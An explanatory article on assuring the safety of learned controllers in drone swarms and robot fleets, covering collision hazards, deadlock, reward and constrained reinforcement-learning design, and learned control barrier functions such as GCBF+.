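# Safety assurance for learned controllers in drone swarms and robot fleets

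## What is a learned swarm controller, and what does assuring it mean?

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers can write it by hand or train it. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network. Training sets its internal numbers using recorded data or trial and error in a simulator. When dozens of robots share a space and each runs such a policy, whether they collide depends on how the copies react to one another, which nobody has written down. Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

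### Swarms and fleets

A swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate mainly through local sensing and messages, with no central computer steering each one. Its collective behaviour emerges from interactions between neighbours. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with traditional multi-robot systems, which are under central or hierarchical control. A fleet is a group of robots under one operator, often with a central system that schedules or routes them, as with the carts in a large warehouse.

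The line between swarms and fleets is getting harder to draw. Traditionally, a swarm consists of simple, identical robots that rely only on local sensing. *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (Hauert, 2026) argues for moving beyond this to specialised robots with onboard AI and global or nearly global communication. Such a swarm looks a good deal like a fleet. For safety, it is probably more useful to ask what each robot does when the central computer or the link to it fails than whether the system is a swarm or a fleet.

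A central planner can rule out conflicts before any robot moves. But Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, their survey of robots in tight spaces, that the computation grows rapidly with the number of robots, so these planners suit structured places and moderate numbers. A swarm avoids that computation but gives up the central planner's view of the whole group.

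### Where the learning sits

It is hard to judge the risk of robots that use AI without knowing which layer is learned. The lowest layer issues motor commands. Collision avoidance, the layer above, picks a speed and direction for the next moment, and routing, the layer above that, determines which robots go where and in what order. Perception supplies information to all three layers.

One example is a South Korean drone swarm described in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026), in which every follower drone runs the same trained policy. One leader has the route, and the followers exchange no messages and cannot tell which drone is leading. Each follower's network receives the drone's own velocity and orientation, the relative positions and velocities of up to six neighbours, and a coarse map of nearby obstacles from a laser scanner (LiDAR).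 The network outputs a velocity, which a conventional flight controller converts into motor commands. The drones also detect their neighbours by conventional means, using clustering and tracking software to pick out the bright returns from reflective tape on each drone.

The learning here is in the middle layer. The flight controller below it keeps the drone stable but will still carry out a velocity command that leads into a tree. Other designs put the learning elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) places it at the traffic layer, and *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) combines a learned local policy with a conventional path planner. When robots block one another, the planner computes a short joint plan for the affected robots, which they execute in step before the policy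 resumes.

The safety evidence needed depends heavily on which part of the controller is learned. If a learned router sends two warehouse carts down the same aisle, certified brakes stop them with only a delay, provided the brakes work at that speed, with that load and on that floor. A learned flight controller has no such backup, so a bad thrust command can bring the drone down within seconds. With learned perception, even a sound avoidance rule will not avoid a neighbour that the detector has missed.

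### What can go wrong

The main hazards are these:

- Two robots collide. In the air even light contact can end both flights.
- A robot strikes an obstacle, perhaps a thin branch or cable that its sensor resolves poorly.
- A robot hits a person, or falls on one.
- One drone flies through another's downwash, the column of air that rotors push down, and loses height or control without any contact.
- Links drop out through jamming, interference or distance, and robots act on stale information about each other.
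- Positioning fails. Robots can keep perfect spacing on the map while the map is wrong.
- A robot leaves the area in which it has permission to operate.
- Robots block one another and cannot proceed, a state known as deadlock.
- Every robot has the same fault, because every robot runs the same network.

Attackers can cause several of these deliberately. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, ask about hacking, physical harm and faulty behaviour twice each, once for the single robot and once for the swarm. Their example is a hundred small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. One robot is too small to damage a boat, but all of them in the same spot might. Likewise, warehouse robots that each behave correctly could still come to rest across an emergency exit, and inspecting robots one at a time will not find this kind of problem.

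The swarm literature has tended to give shared faults too little attention. Winfield and colleagues list robustness as the key advantage of swarms, partly because decentralised control leaves "no common-mode failure point", meaning no single fault that disables the whole swarm at once. This is a fair point about control structure, but it is much less convincing when all the robots carry identical copies of one network. If the policy of Choi and colleagues responds wrongly to some kind of obstacle, every follower that meets one could make the same error. Using identical copies means engineers need to examine only one policy, which is an advantage, but the robots may fail together.

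### Safe but stuck

Safety, in the narrow sense, means that nothing bad happens. A robot that never moves is safe in this sense, so assurance also has to consider liveness, which means that the task eventually gets done. This is a practical problem, as Chandra and colleagues report that roboticists frequently see robots stay put for safety and end up in deadlock as a result.

Their standard example is two robots that arrive at a doorway from opposite sides with the same information and the same incentives. Several collision-free solutions exist, but nothing determines which one the robots will use. Running the same policy on both robots does not help, because the two copies will give matching commands for matching observations, at least until sensor noise or a deliberate tie-breaker makes the commands differ.

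A collision rule for pairs of robots cannot rule out deadlock, because it only identifies unsafe states, whereas deadlock depends on a whole sequence of moves and responses. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) therefore concludes that liveness needs an explicit mechanism. It also warns against designing that mechanism separately from the safety layer, which may reject the motion that would have cleared the jam. Computer science has older remedies for deadlock. The Banker's algorithm grants a request for a resource only if at least one process could still finish with every other process making its maximum demands. The "ostrich algorithm" ignores deadlocks when preventing them would be more trouble than the deadlocks themselves. That may be tolerable for carts in an empty aisle, but it is a bad idea for drones, which run down their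 batteries while they wait.

Written requirements can cover both safety and performance. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for assuring swarms and applies it to robots that store and fetch coats at public events. Its example requirements allow less than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day of faultless operation. They also require that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at any time, and that each robot outside the site moves at least every 100 seconds. These requirements conflict because the easiest way to avoid collisions is to slow all the robots down.

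### Why numbers matter

A swarm of *n* robots has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight robots make 28 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Most pairs in a large swarm are far apart at any moment, so this count overstates the work of avoiding collisions. But many different pairs may meet over a long run, and a robot that swerves away from one neighbour can move towards another.

Small individual risks also add up. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 99% chance of finishing a run without a failure, independently of the rest. The chance that all 100 do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For all 100 to succeed in 99% of runs, each robot would need about a 99.99% chance of success. So it matters whether a study reports the share of robots that stayed safe or the share of runs in which every robot did.

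Assuming that robots fail independently is a simplification, and it can make the estimated chance of a run without failures too high or too low. If all 100 robots share one flaw and always fail together, 99% of runs have no failures and the other 1% lose every robot. If exactly one robot fails in every run, and each robot fails equally often, each is still 99% safe but every run has a failure. So when each robot is 99% safe, the chance of a run without failures can be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

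The Korean drones show how far off the simple calculation can be. Choi and colleagues trained their policy with four followers and then, without retraining, ran it with other numbers in simulation, 100 trials each. With obstacles at least 5 metres apart, four followers and their leader succeeded in 97% of trials. If that risk simply accumulated drone by drone, ten followers should manage about 93%. They managed 46%. The cause was largely geometric: the followers spread out sideways to keep each other in the scanner's narrow vertical view, and a flock 4.6 metres across barely fits through a 5-metre gap. (A trial counted as a failure if any drone collided or left the altitude limits, or if all the followers lost the leader, so the figure mixes safety with liveness.)

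Larger swarms can also fail to make progress because of a few broken members. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield ran ten small laboratory robots towards a beacon and disabled some on purpose. A completely dead robot caused only a small delay, and the others left it behind in 387 seconds on average, against a baseline of 328. A robot whose motors had failed but whose signalling still worked kept attracting its neighbours, and the escape took 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs out of ten. Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled larger swarms, assuming that robots fail independently after an average of eight hours and that a swarm needs 90% of its members working. At 40 robots, the modelled reliability was about 0.5. The model's constants come from trials with ten robots, so the exact figure deserves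 little weight, but it is hard to dispute that reliability falls as swarms grow, because a bigger swarm has more failures and takes longer to get away from each one.

### What assurance asks for

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) defines safety assurance as the activities and documents that sufficiently justify the claim that the risks are acceptable. A good record alone does not meet that standard. Choi and colleagues flew five real drones at five sites without a collision, which is encouraging, but they report only one flight per site, too few to learn much about how often the swarm would fail.

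A safety case presents the justification as a structured argument with supporting evidence. Its claims hold only under stated operating conditions, which cover places, weather, traffic, robot numbers and faults. For the coat-carrying swarm, Abeywickrama and colleagues specify a dry, smooth floor with an incline of at most 20 degrees, no step above half a centimetre, and up to four objects per square metre. They also require people to carry devices that tell the robots where they are. This requirement seems especially important because robots must slow down within 3 metres of an attendee, but it is the only one the team did not validate in simulation. Claims are also limited by the number of robots, so a claim about five drones in 5-metre gaps does not extend to eleven.

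### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

In conventional aircraft development, engineers start from requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and check that every lower requirement serves a higher one. A reviewer can trace a piece of code to the requirement behind it.

Training breaks this chain at its lowest level. As the FAA explains, a designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe a trained network, which may consist of thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic. The weights are in effect the lowest-level requirements, and no one can trace them to the requirements above. The usual analysis of how each part might fail, and with what effect, is also harder because the network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance. The software and chips that compute the network can still go through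 ordinary checks, and if the network stays fixed in service, its developer can assess one version at a time. The FAA regards systems that keep learning in operation as a research topic.

The drone policy is an example of this break. Suppose a requirement read "followers stay 1.6 metres apart". The nearest equivalent in the work of Choi and colleagues is a training penalty for coming closer than 1.6 metres, which training balances against other rewards and penalties. In simulated trials with 5-metre gaps, the distance between the closest pair averaged 1.51 metres with four followers and 1.32 metres with ten. Both averages are below 1.6 metres, though well above the 0.4 metres that counts as a collision. The training terms also don't match behaviours one for one. After retraining without the obstacle-avoidance term, the swarm still succeeded in 86% of those trials. Without the term for stable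 flight, it succeeded in 3%, because followers drifted in altitude and lost sight of one another.

Swarms also have safety properties that arise only at the level of the swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that existing international standards for industrial and service robots cover the individual robot and leave these properties out. Fully traceable code in each robot would not close that gap.

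Engineers therefore rely on four other kinds of evidence. The first is mathematical proof, for which *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) lists three main tools: sets of states that a controller can always keep the robot inside, control barrier functions (which limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of a safe region), and backup policies. The second is runtime monitoring, in which a trusted monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when needed. The third is testing, in simulators and on hardware, although *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) cautions that simulations and field tests cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour. The fourth is operating experience, of which swarms have far less than fleets. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in real-world use when they wrote.

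## How do robots learn to avoid each other?

Most learned swarm controllers train together in a simulator, then each controls its own robot independently. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution. Training can use information that no robot will have in operation, such as the exact position of every other robot.

### One policy on every robot

The usual procedure runs as follows:

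1. Engineers run many copies of a simulator in parallel, each with several robots in it.
2. Every simulated robot runs the same network on its own observations, so robots in different positions act differently.
3. The simulator moves all the robots forward one step, checks for collisions and scores the result.
4. A training algorithm pools the experience of all the robots and adjusts the one shared set of weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
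5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, often for hundreds of millions of time steps.
6. The engineers freeze the weights and load a copy onto each real robot, which then works from its own sensors and, in some designs, messages from its neighbours.

Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the score from the current situation. Comparing this prediction with the actual score shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic is used only in simulation, so it can use information about the whole swarm, but Lorentz, Wahba and colleagues (2025), in *CrazyMARL*, gave theirs only what a single drone observes. They then flew two real Crazyflies, which are palm-sized research drones, carrying a load on cables. Each drone computed its own motor commands 250 times a second.

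A single network commanding the whole swarm would have to choose from too many joint moves, since ten robots with five possible moves each have almost ten million combinations. A shared policy avoids this problem and can often run on more robots than it was trained with.

The drawback is that the policy is trained only with copies of itself. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a safety condition along with the controller, and states that the condition holds in operation if all the other robots follow the policy used in training. A fleet halfway through a software update or a visiting robot from another operator would break that assumption.

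Robots trained alone do worse in crowds than robots trained in groups. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, compared the two in crowded simulated scenes with four-legged robots. Fewer of the robots trained alone finished, and more of them tipped over.

### Three sources of training signal

The simplest approach is to imitate an expert. A planner with perfect knowledge of the simulated world computes good commands, and the network learns to produce the same commands from sensor data. Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* to train drones to fly as a group using camera images, without sharing positions. The network learned to pick out the other drones in the images.

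A controller trained to imitate an expert can make small errors that lead it into situations the expert never visited. The standard remedy, called DAgger, lets this student fly and trains it on what the expert would have done in the states it reached. But the student will rarely do better than its expert. Choi and colleagues trained a LiDAR-guided swarm with reinforcement learning and compared it with the expert from an imitation system, using the expert's performance as the best case for any student trained to imitate it. The expert, which combined flocking rules with repulsion from obstacles, got a simulated swarm through a realistic forest in 22% of trials, compared with 72% for the reinforcement-trained policy.

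Multi-agent reinforcement learning needs no expert. The robots try slightly random commands, and the algorithm makes commands that score better than expected more likely. A popular algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can shift the policy. PPO needs a lot of data because it treats the simulator as a black box, so it gets a score for each command but no information about how to improve the command.

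A differentiable simulator supplies the missing direction for adjusting the network's weights. Its equations let the computer calculate how a small change in a command would alter every later position, and therefore the score. The computer can then trace that effect back to the weights. *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method with a very crude model that treats a drone as a single point with thrust, delay and air drag. The simulator represents other drones as spherical obstacles. The penalty for nearing an obstacle scales with the speed of approach, so a drone hovering beside one incurs no penalty. The training signal also fades with time, because otherwise obstacles far beyond the camera's range would dominate it.

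The method needed about a tenth as many samples as PPO. Six real drones, three on each side of a narrow gate, swapped sides without exchanging messages, and some waited or backed off to let others through. However, they relied on a motion-capture system for their velocity and the direction of their goals. The journal version, *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025), reports a 90% success rate for single drones in complex unknown environments.

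Legs make and break contact with the ground, which is hard to differentiate, so the quadruped team used an accurate conventional simulator to move the robots and a simple differentiable model only to calculate the updates. Training matched PPO's final reward with 2% of the samples. In a simulated maze, all 128 robots got through, and fewer than 3% failed in groups of up to 512, which could still mean 15 failures in the largest group. A robot failed if it ran out of time or tipped over. The failure rate is not a collision rate, because bumps that left both robots upright did not count, and the robots often touched the walls at exits.

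The quadrupeds also learned to pass each other on the right, although the training objective did not require it. This is one way to break the tie when identical robots meet at a doorway, but nothing guarantees that the learned behavior will hold in a new layout.

### A collision penalty is a price

Whatever the algorithm, somebody has to write down what counts as good behaviour. For a comparison in the *GCBF+* paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an existing reinforcement learning method called InforMARL with a fairly typical reward. At each time step, each robot receives

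reward = λ_goal · G − λ_nom · ½‖u − u_nom‖² − λ_col · C

- **G** is 1 when the robot is within one robot diameter of its goal, and 0 otherwise.
- **u** is the robot's command, and **u_nom** is the command of a simple controller that heads for the goal and ignores everyone else. The middle term therefore charges for the effort of a detour.
- **C** is 1 when two robots overlap. It falls steadily to 0 as the distance between their centres grows from one diameter to two.
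- The **λ**s are weights that the designer chooses.

This formula penalizes collisions but does not forbid them. For one simulated robot, the team set λ_goal to 0.1 and λ_col to 2, so each step of overlap subtracts 2 from the reward and each step at the goal adds 0.1. Ignoring the smaller terms and any discounting of later rewards, a robot earns more total reward by overlapping another for one step if that gets it to the goal 21 steps earlier. At 0.03 seconds a step, 21 steps take about 0.6 seconds.

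A large penalty can also be smaller than it looks. In *AttentionSwarm* (Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues, 2025), a drone loses 100 points for a collision and otherwise earns 1/(d + 0.001) per step, where d is its distance from the centre of a gate. If d is in metres, a drone 10 centimetres away earns about 9.9 points a step, so eleven steps there more than pay for a crash. (The system adds a learned safety term, so the penalty is not its only protection.)

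Ending the episode after a collision may deter collisions more than the penalty itself. Choi and colleagues deduct only 10 points for a collision, but they also end the episode. A follower in good formation can earn up to 3 points a step for steady flight and for keeping its neighbours in view. With the discount they used, earning 3 points at every future step is worth about 300 points, so losing those rewards is a much bigger deterrent than the 10-point penalty. This only works if the robot can expect to gain points by continuing. When most steps lose points, crashing early stops the losses, and Lorentz and colleagues kept most of their reward terms between 0 and 1 partly to avoid teaching this.

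*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how designers can calculate the crash risk at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected score under a reward function. If arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −10, the break-even point is one crash in eleven trips. Seven of nine published driving rewards gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway than to one that never left. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would be worthwhile at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The same calculation works for any robot that can stay put.

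Designers can raise the penalty for collisions, but a policy early in training collides often whenever it moves, so a very high penalty teaches it to stay still. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight InforMARL gives to this penalty, using a simulated robot whose commands set its acceleration. InforMARL performed well only for weights between about 1 and 10. Below that range, the robots pursued their goals at the expense of safety, and above it they were safe but often failed to reach their goals.

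The test covers one simulated robot and comes from the developers of a rival method, so the exact range deserves little trust. Still, performance does seem sensitive to the reward weights. The same team used collision weights from 1 to 5 for different robot models. When Choi and colleagues gave all their reward terms equal weight, success among pillars with 5-metre gaps fell from 97% to 54%.

A weight that suits one density of robots may also be wrong for another. When Zhang and colleagues put more robots in the same space, up to 1,024, nearly all the InforMARL robots still reached their goals, but the share that never collided (the safety rate) dropped significantly.

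### Letting the algorithm set the price

Constrained training replaces the hand-picked weight with a limit. The designer defines a cost, such as the number of collisions in a run, and a budget d. Training then seeks the policy with the highest expected reward J_R whose expected cost J_C is at most d. The standard method, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) writes out for several agents, combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

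L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The algorithm alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing the multiplier λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. If the robots collide more than the budget allows, λ rises and collisions become more expensive. If they collide less, λ falls. For any fixed λ, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ as the penalty weight. So the designer no longer has to guess the price, but it is still a price.

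The budget also applies only to an average. If it allows 0.01 collisions per run, a policy can meet it with one collision in every 100 runs, or with 100 collisions in one run out of every 10,000. Within a single run, an agent may also break a constraint at particular steps while its total cost stays below the limit, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

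The mathematical guarantee involves yet another average. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d), so adding up K updates gives

(average of J_C over K updates) − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this bound. If λ grows more slowly than K, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the long-run average cost meets the budget. But that average covers every policy produced during training, and engineers deploy only one of them, usually the last. If training converges fully, the final policy also meets the budget, but only on average and only in the simulated conditions.

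Setting the budget to zero works badly in practice, although in principle it should prevent collisions, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if collisions essentially never happen. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. The cost can never fall below zero, so λ can rise but never come down, and as it grows it magnifies the training updates until they become unstable. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a zero budget for collisions but caps λ, which brings back a maximum penalty that robots may accept in exchange for a higher reward.

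The method of Zhang and colleagues, Def-MARL, has no multiplier. It sets a target z for the task cost J and trains the policy to minimise

max(h, J − z)

where h measures the worst safety violation by any robot at any time and is positive when something is unsafe. With a generous enough z, an unsafe policy's violation is the larger term, so training works on that alone and cannot trade it for speed. In operation the robots look for the smallest z that keeps them safe. Crazyflies running Def-MARL had safety and success rates of 100% on two collaborative tasks. This is a better statement of what people want from a safe swarm, but a trained network only approximates the solution, so zero violations is a target and not a guarantee.

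### Swarms that fly without messages

Early end-to-end policies for quadrotor swarms used a neural network to turn local observations directly into motor commands. By 2024, Huang, Yang and colleagues had such a policy working on real drones among dense obstacles without retraining. However, according to Choi and colleagues, it relied on continuous communication between the drones.

Later research has removed some of these supports and made the simulators harder. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four racing drones in each of 144 parallel simulations and models their aerodynamic effects on each other, which the point-mass simulator leaves out. *Learning safe and decentralized flight for aerial swarms* (2026) adds separate tracking of moving obstacles and reports flights with several real quadrotors.

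The LiDAR swarm that Choi and colleagues presented in January 2026 uses neither messages nor external positioning. They trained it with PPO in 512 parallel simulations for 500 million time steps. In each simulation, a leader using a conventional path planner and four followers flew among randomly placed pillars towards a goal 30 metres away. They varied the leader's speed, the goal and the drones' starting orientations between runs, a form of domain randomization.

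The simulator took the true positions of each follower's neighbours and degraded them to resemble real sensing. It added errors of about 2 centimetres in position and 5 centimetres per second in velocity, delayed the neighbour data by 0.2 seconds, and hid any drone that was behind another or outside the scanner's view.

The reward has terms for staying close but not too close, avoiding obstacles, flying level at the leader's height and keeping neighbours in view. The team left out a common flocking rule, matching the neighbours' velocity, because averaging everyone's velocity would weaken the followers' response to the leader's turns. When the team removed the flocking term, the followers hovered at the start while the leader flew away, and no trial succeeded.

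On the real flights, one per site, the five drones did all their sensing and computing on board.

| Site | Mean distance between closest pair (m) | Mean distance to nearest obstacle (m) | Mean flock radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered blocks, indoors | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.31 |
| Wall, indoors | 1.39 | 4.25 | 2.54 |
| Pillars, outdoors | 1.34 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
| Display tower, outdoors | 1.55 | 5.82 | 2.60 |
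| Short forest, outdoors | 1.36 | 1.57 | 2.30 |

The first measure, which Choi and colleagues call "minimum separation", is the distance between the closest pair of drones averaged over the whole flight, so at times the drones must have come closer than this. However, the team reports that separation always stayed above the 0.4-metre collision threshold.

The last column is more worrying, because the real five-drone swarms had an average radius of 2.3 to 2.9 metres, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 metres in simulation. The real swarms were about as wide as the simulated swarm with ten followers, which failed more than half the time in 5-metre gaps. They may have spread out for different reasons, and the real sites had different layouts, but the 97% simulated success rate for five drones is probably too optimistic for real gaps that narrow.

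The drones are also limited by what they can detect. In hardware tests, the system found every neighbour within the scanner's field of view, and 99.2% of its detections were real drones. But the scanner covers only 7 degrees below horizontal, and detection becomes unreliable beyond about 10 metres. Training therefore rewards a follower that has lost sight of all its neighbours for moving towards a height of 1 metre, where it may detect them again. This manoeuvre would be dangerous above a crowd, although it is reasonable among pillars.

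## What does a barrier function guarantee when it is learned?

Reward training penalizes collisions, and constrained training limits how often they happen on average. A control barrier function instead sets a condition on the robots' commands that rules out collisions as long as the robots meet it at every moment. For simple robots, engineers can write such a function by hand and prove that it works. For large groups with complicated motion, they increasingly train a neural network to serve as the function, but training alone does not prove that it works.

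### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives a number for every state of the system, where the state includes velocities as well as positions. The states with h ≥ 0 form a set that must not contain any collisions. The controller has to choose commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all when it reaches zero, so a system that starts in the set stays in it. With the linear choice of α, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−kt), so it can become very small but never negative.

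A function qualifies as a barrier only if, for every state in the set, the motors can carry out at least one command that meets the condition. The distance between two drones fails this test because drones a metre apart may be closing too fast to stop.

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other. Each has a radius r of 0.25 m, their centres are d = 5 m apart, and each can brake at a = 2 m/s². They touch when their centres are 0.5 m apart, so they have 4.5 m in which to stop. Braking together, they reduce their closing speed v by 2a = 4 m/s every second, and they need v²/(4a) metres to stop. They can avoid contact only if

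v² ≤ 4a(d − 2r) = 4 × 2 × 4.5 = 36

The closing speed can therefore be at most 6 m/s, or 3 m/s for each drone. A suitable barrier is the difference between the highest safe closing speed and the actual one:

h = √(4a(d − 2r)) − v

At a closing speed of 6 m/s, h is zero and the condition makes both drones brake as hard as they can. At 4 m/s, h is 2, and the required braking depends on k. With k = 0.1, the closing speed must fall by about 2.5 m/s every second. With k = 1, it must fall by only about 0.7 m/s every second, and with k = 10 the drones need not brake yet. A larger k therefore lets robots brake later.

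### Turning the condition into a filter

A safety filter applies this condition to a controller that takes no account of collisions. At each time step, that "nominal" controller proposes a command u_nom, and the filter finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 and the actuator limits

In many robot models the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the barrier condition a linear inequality in u. The problem is then a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second. If the proposed command is already safe, the filter does not change it.

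*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) examines this guarantee for one simulated quadrotor among circular obstacles. With a single obstacle and no acceleration limit, the filter adds just enough acceleration, directly away from the obstacle's centre, to meet the barrier condition. Without the filter, the drone cut more than 1.4 m into the required clearance. With it, the drone came within 1 mm of the clearance boundary but did not cross it. This matches the theory, but because the filter lets the drone reach the edge of the safe region, designers must build any allowance for sensor error into the barrier function h. The proof also assumes that obstacle positions are known exactly and that the filter's quadratic program always has a solution, which tight acceleration limits can prevent.

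### Where hand-made barriers run into trouble

A robot with ten neighbours must meet ten pairwise conditions at once, and it may have no command within its limits that meets them all. One quadratic program can choose commands for the whole group together, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed the learned barrier GCBF+, could not run this centralized version with more than 32 robots. The usual alternative gives each robot in a pair half of the correction, which works only if both robots do their half. In the head-on example, if one drone holds its velocity, the highest safe closing speed drops from 6 m/s to about 4.2 m/s. A robot that expects a passing obstacle to cooperate may therefore hit it, but a robot that treats every neighbour as uncooperative will move more cautiously than it needs to.

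A barrier can also fail if it ignores actuator limits. A common hand-made barrier uses only the distance between robots and its rate of change. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, robots using this barrier with k = 1 needed more force than their actuators could supply, and many collided. With k = 0.1 they were about as safe as with GCBF+, but far fewer reached their goals. The team also tested a general version of the head-on barrier, which accounts for the limits. Its safety rate was close to 100%, but few robots reached their goals because they had to brake as hard as possible whenever the quadratic program had no solution. This barrier also works only for robots whose commands directly set their acceleration.

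Proofs for these filters usually assume that the controller acts continuously, but real controllers act in steps. If the two drones are at the 6 m/s limit and brake 0.03 seconds late, they lose 18 cm of the gap and collide at a closing speed of 1.2 m/s. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors of this kind explain the few collisions they saw with the limit-aware barrier.

A proof also doesn't cover a robot that moves differently from the model. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a racing car with sliding tyres and delayed motors on 200 cluttered tracks. At 4 m/s, with its planner alone, the car hit something or left the track in 12 runs. Adding a hand-made filter with a proof that was valid only for a simpler car model raised the number to 70.

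Finally, cautious filters can cause deadlock. Suppose each drone's goal lies directly behind the other drone. Both nominal controllers command acceleration along the line between them, and the filter's correction acts along the same line, so neither drone moves sideways and both stop. The filter minimises the change to the current command, so it does not choose a detour that requires a large change now, even if the detour would let the drones reach their goals later. Xie, Zhan and Chin (2026), in *FORMULA*, describe a similar problem for robots in formation. Followers tend to freeze in front of obstacles because stopping is often the safest command in clutter. Their method detects robots that safety constraints have nearly stopped and temporarily shifts those robots' target positions in the formation.

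### GCBF+: one barrier for any number of robots

GCBF+ replaces the separate barriers for each pair with one neural network. The network represents a robot, its neighbours and the points where its LiDAR beams hit obstacles as nodes in a graph. From the nodes within a sensing range R, it computes one value of h for that robot. The same network is used for every robot.

To count as a graph barrier, h must meet these requirements:

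- The barrier condition holds for every robot in every arrangement of the group, with all the robots following the policy. The rate dh/dt includes the neighbours' motion as well as the robot's own.
- Nodes at distance R or beyond have no effect on the value of h.
- Small movements of those nodes have no effect on h either.

The requirements about distant nodes prevent h from jumping when a neighbour enters or leaves range. In the trained network, the weight given to each neighbour fell towards zero as its distance approached R, although nothing in the training objective required this.

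The theorem by Zhang and colleagues assumes a valid graph barrier whose safe set contains no collisions. If h is at least zero for every robot at the start, and all the robots keep to the barrier condition, then no robot ever collides, however many there are. The number of robots doesn't matter because each robot's h depends only on its neighbours within range R, and only a limited number can fit there without overlapping. While a robot's neighbours stay the same, the barrier condition keeps h from going below zero. When the neighbours change, h does not jump, so the same argument applies until the next change. An earlier version of the method, in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023), had a theorem only for a fixed number of robots.

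### How GCBF+ trains the barrier

Training fits two networks at once, the barrier h and the policy π that steers each robot. For each robot it minimises the sum

0.2·Σ[γ − dh/dt − αh]⁺ + Σ_safe[γ − h]⁺ + Σ_unsafe[γ + h]⁺ + η·Σ‖π − π_QP‖

where α is now a constant, which the team set to 1, and [y]⁺ means y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The margin γ is 0.02, so training pushes each inequality slightly beyond the bare minimum.

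- **0.2·Σ[γ − dh/dt − αh]⁺** penalizes sampled states where the barrier condition fails.
- **Σ_safe[γ − h]⁺** penalizes states with a "safe" label where h is not clearly positive.
- **Σ_unsafe[γ + h]⁺** penalizes states with an "unsafe" label where h is not clearly negative.
- **η·Σ‖π − π_QP‖** pulls the policy towards π_QP, the commands from a safety filter that uses the current h. The weight η is small.

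The filter solves one quadratic program for the whole group, which is practical with the 8 robots used in training. The policy learns to reproduce the filter's commands from local observations, so the robots don't need to solve the program in operation.

The 2023 version pulled the policy towards the unfiltered nominal commands, so safety and progress competed, as they do in a reward function. The new version pulls it towards π_QP, whose commands already meet the barrier condition wherever the program has a solution. In principle, every term can therefore reach zero together, and the team doesn't have to tune how heavily collisions are penalised. However, π_QP is only as safe as the current h, and when the program has no solution during training, the team lets it violate the condition, with a large penalty.

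The labels come from simulating the current policy for T steps from each sampled state. A state gets a safe label if the robot avoids collisions throughout, and an unsafe label if the robot is already in collision. The remaining states get no label, because a better policy might have avoided the later collision.

The 2023 version treated every state without a collision as safe, which required the barrier function to be positive in all of them. No valid barrier function can be positive in states where a collision has become unavoidable. In simulations with complicated dynamics, fewer than 10% of robots using the old method reached their goals safely, compared with over 55% for GCBF+. The new labels are probably one of the main reasons for the improvement, though GCBF+ also changed the policy's target.

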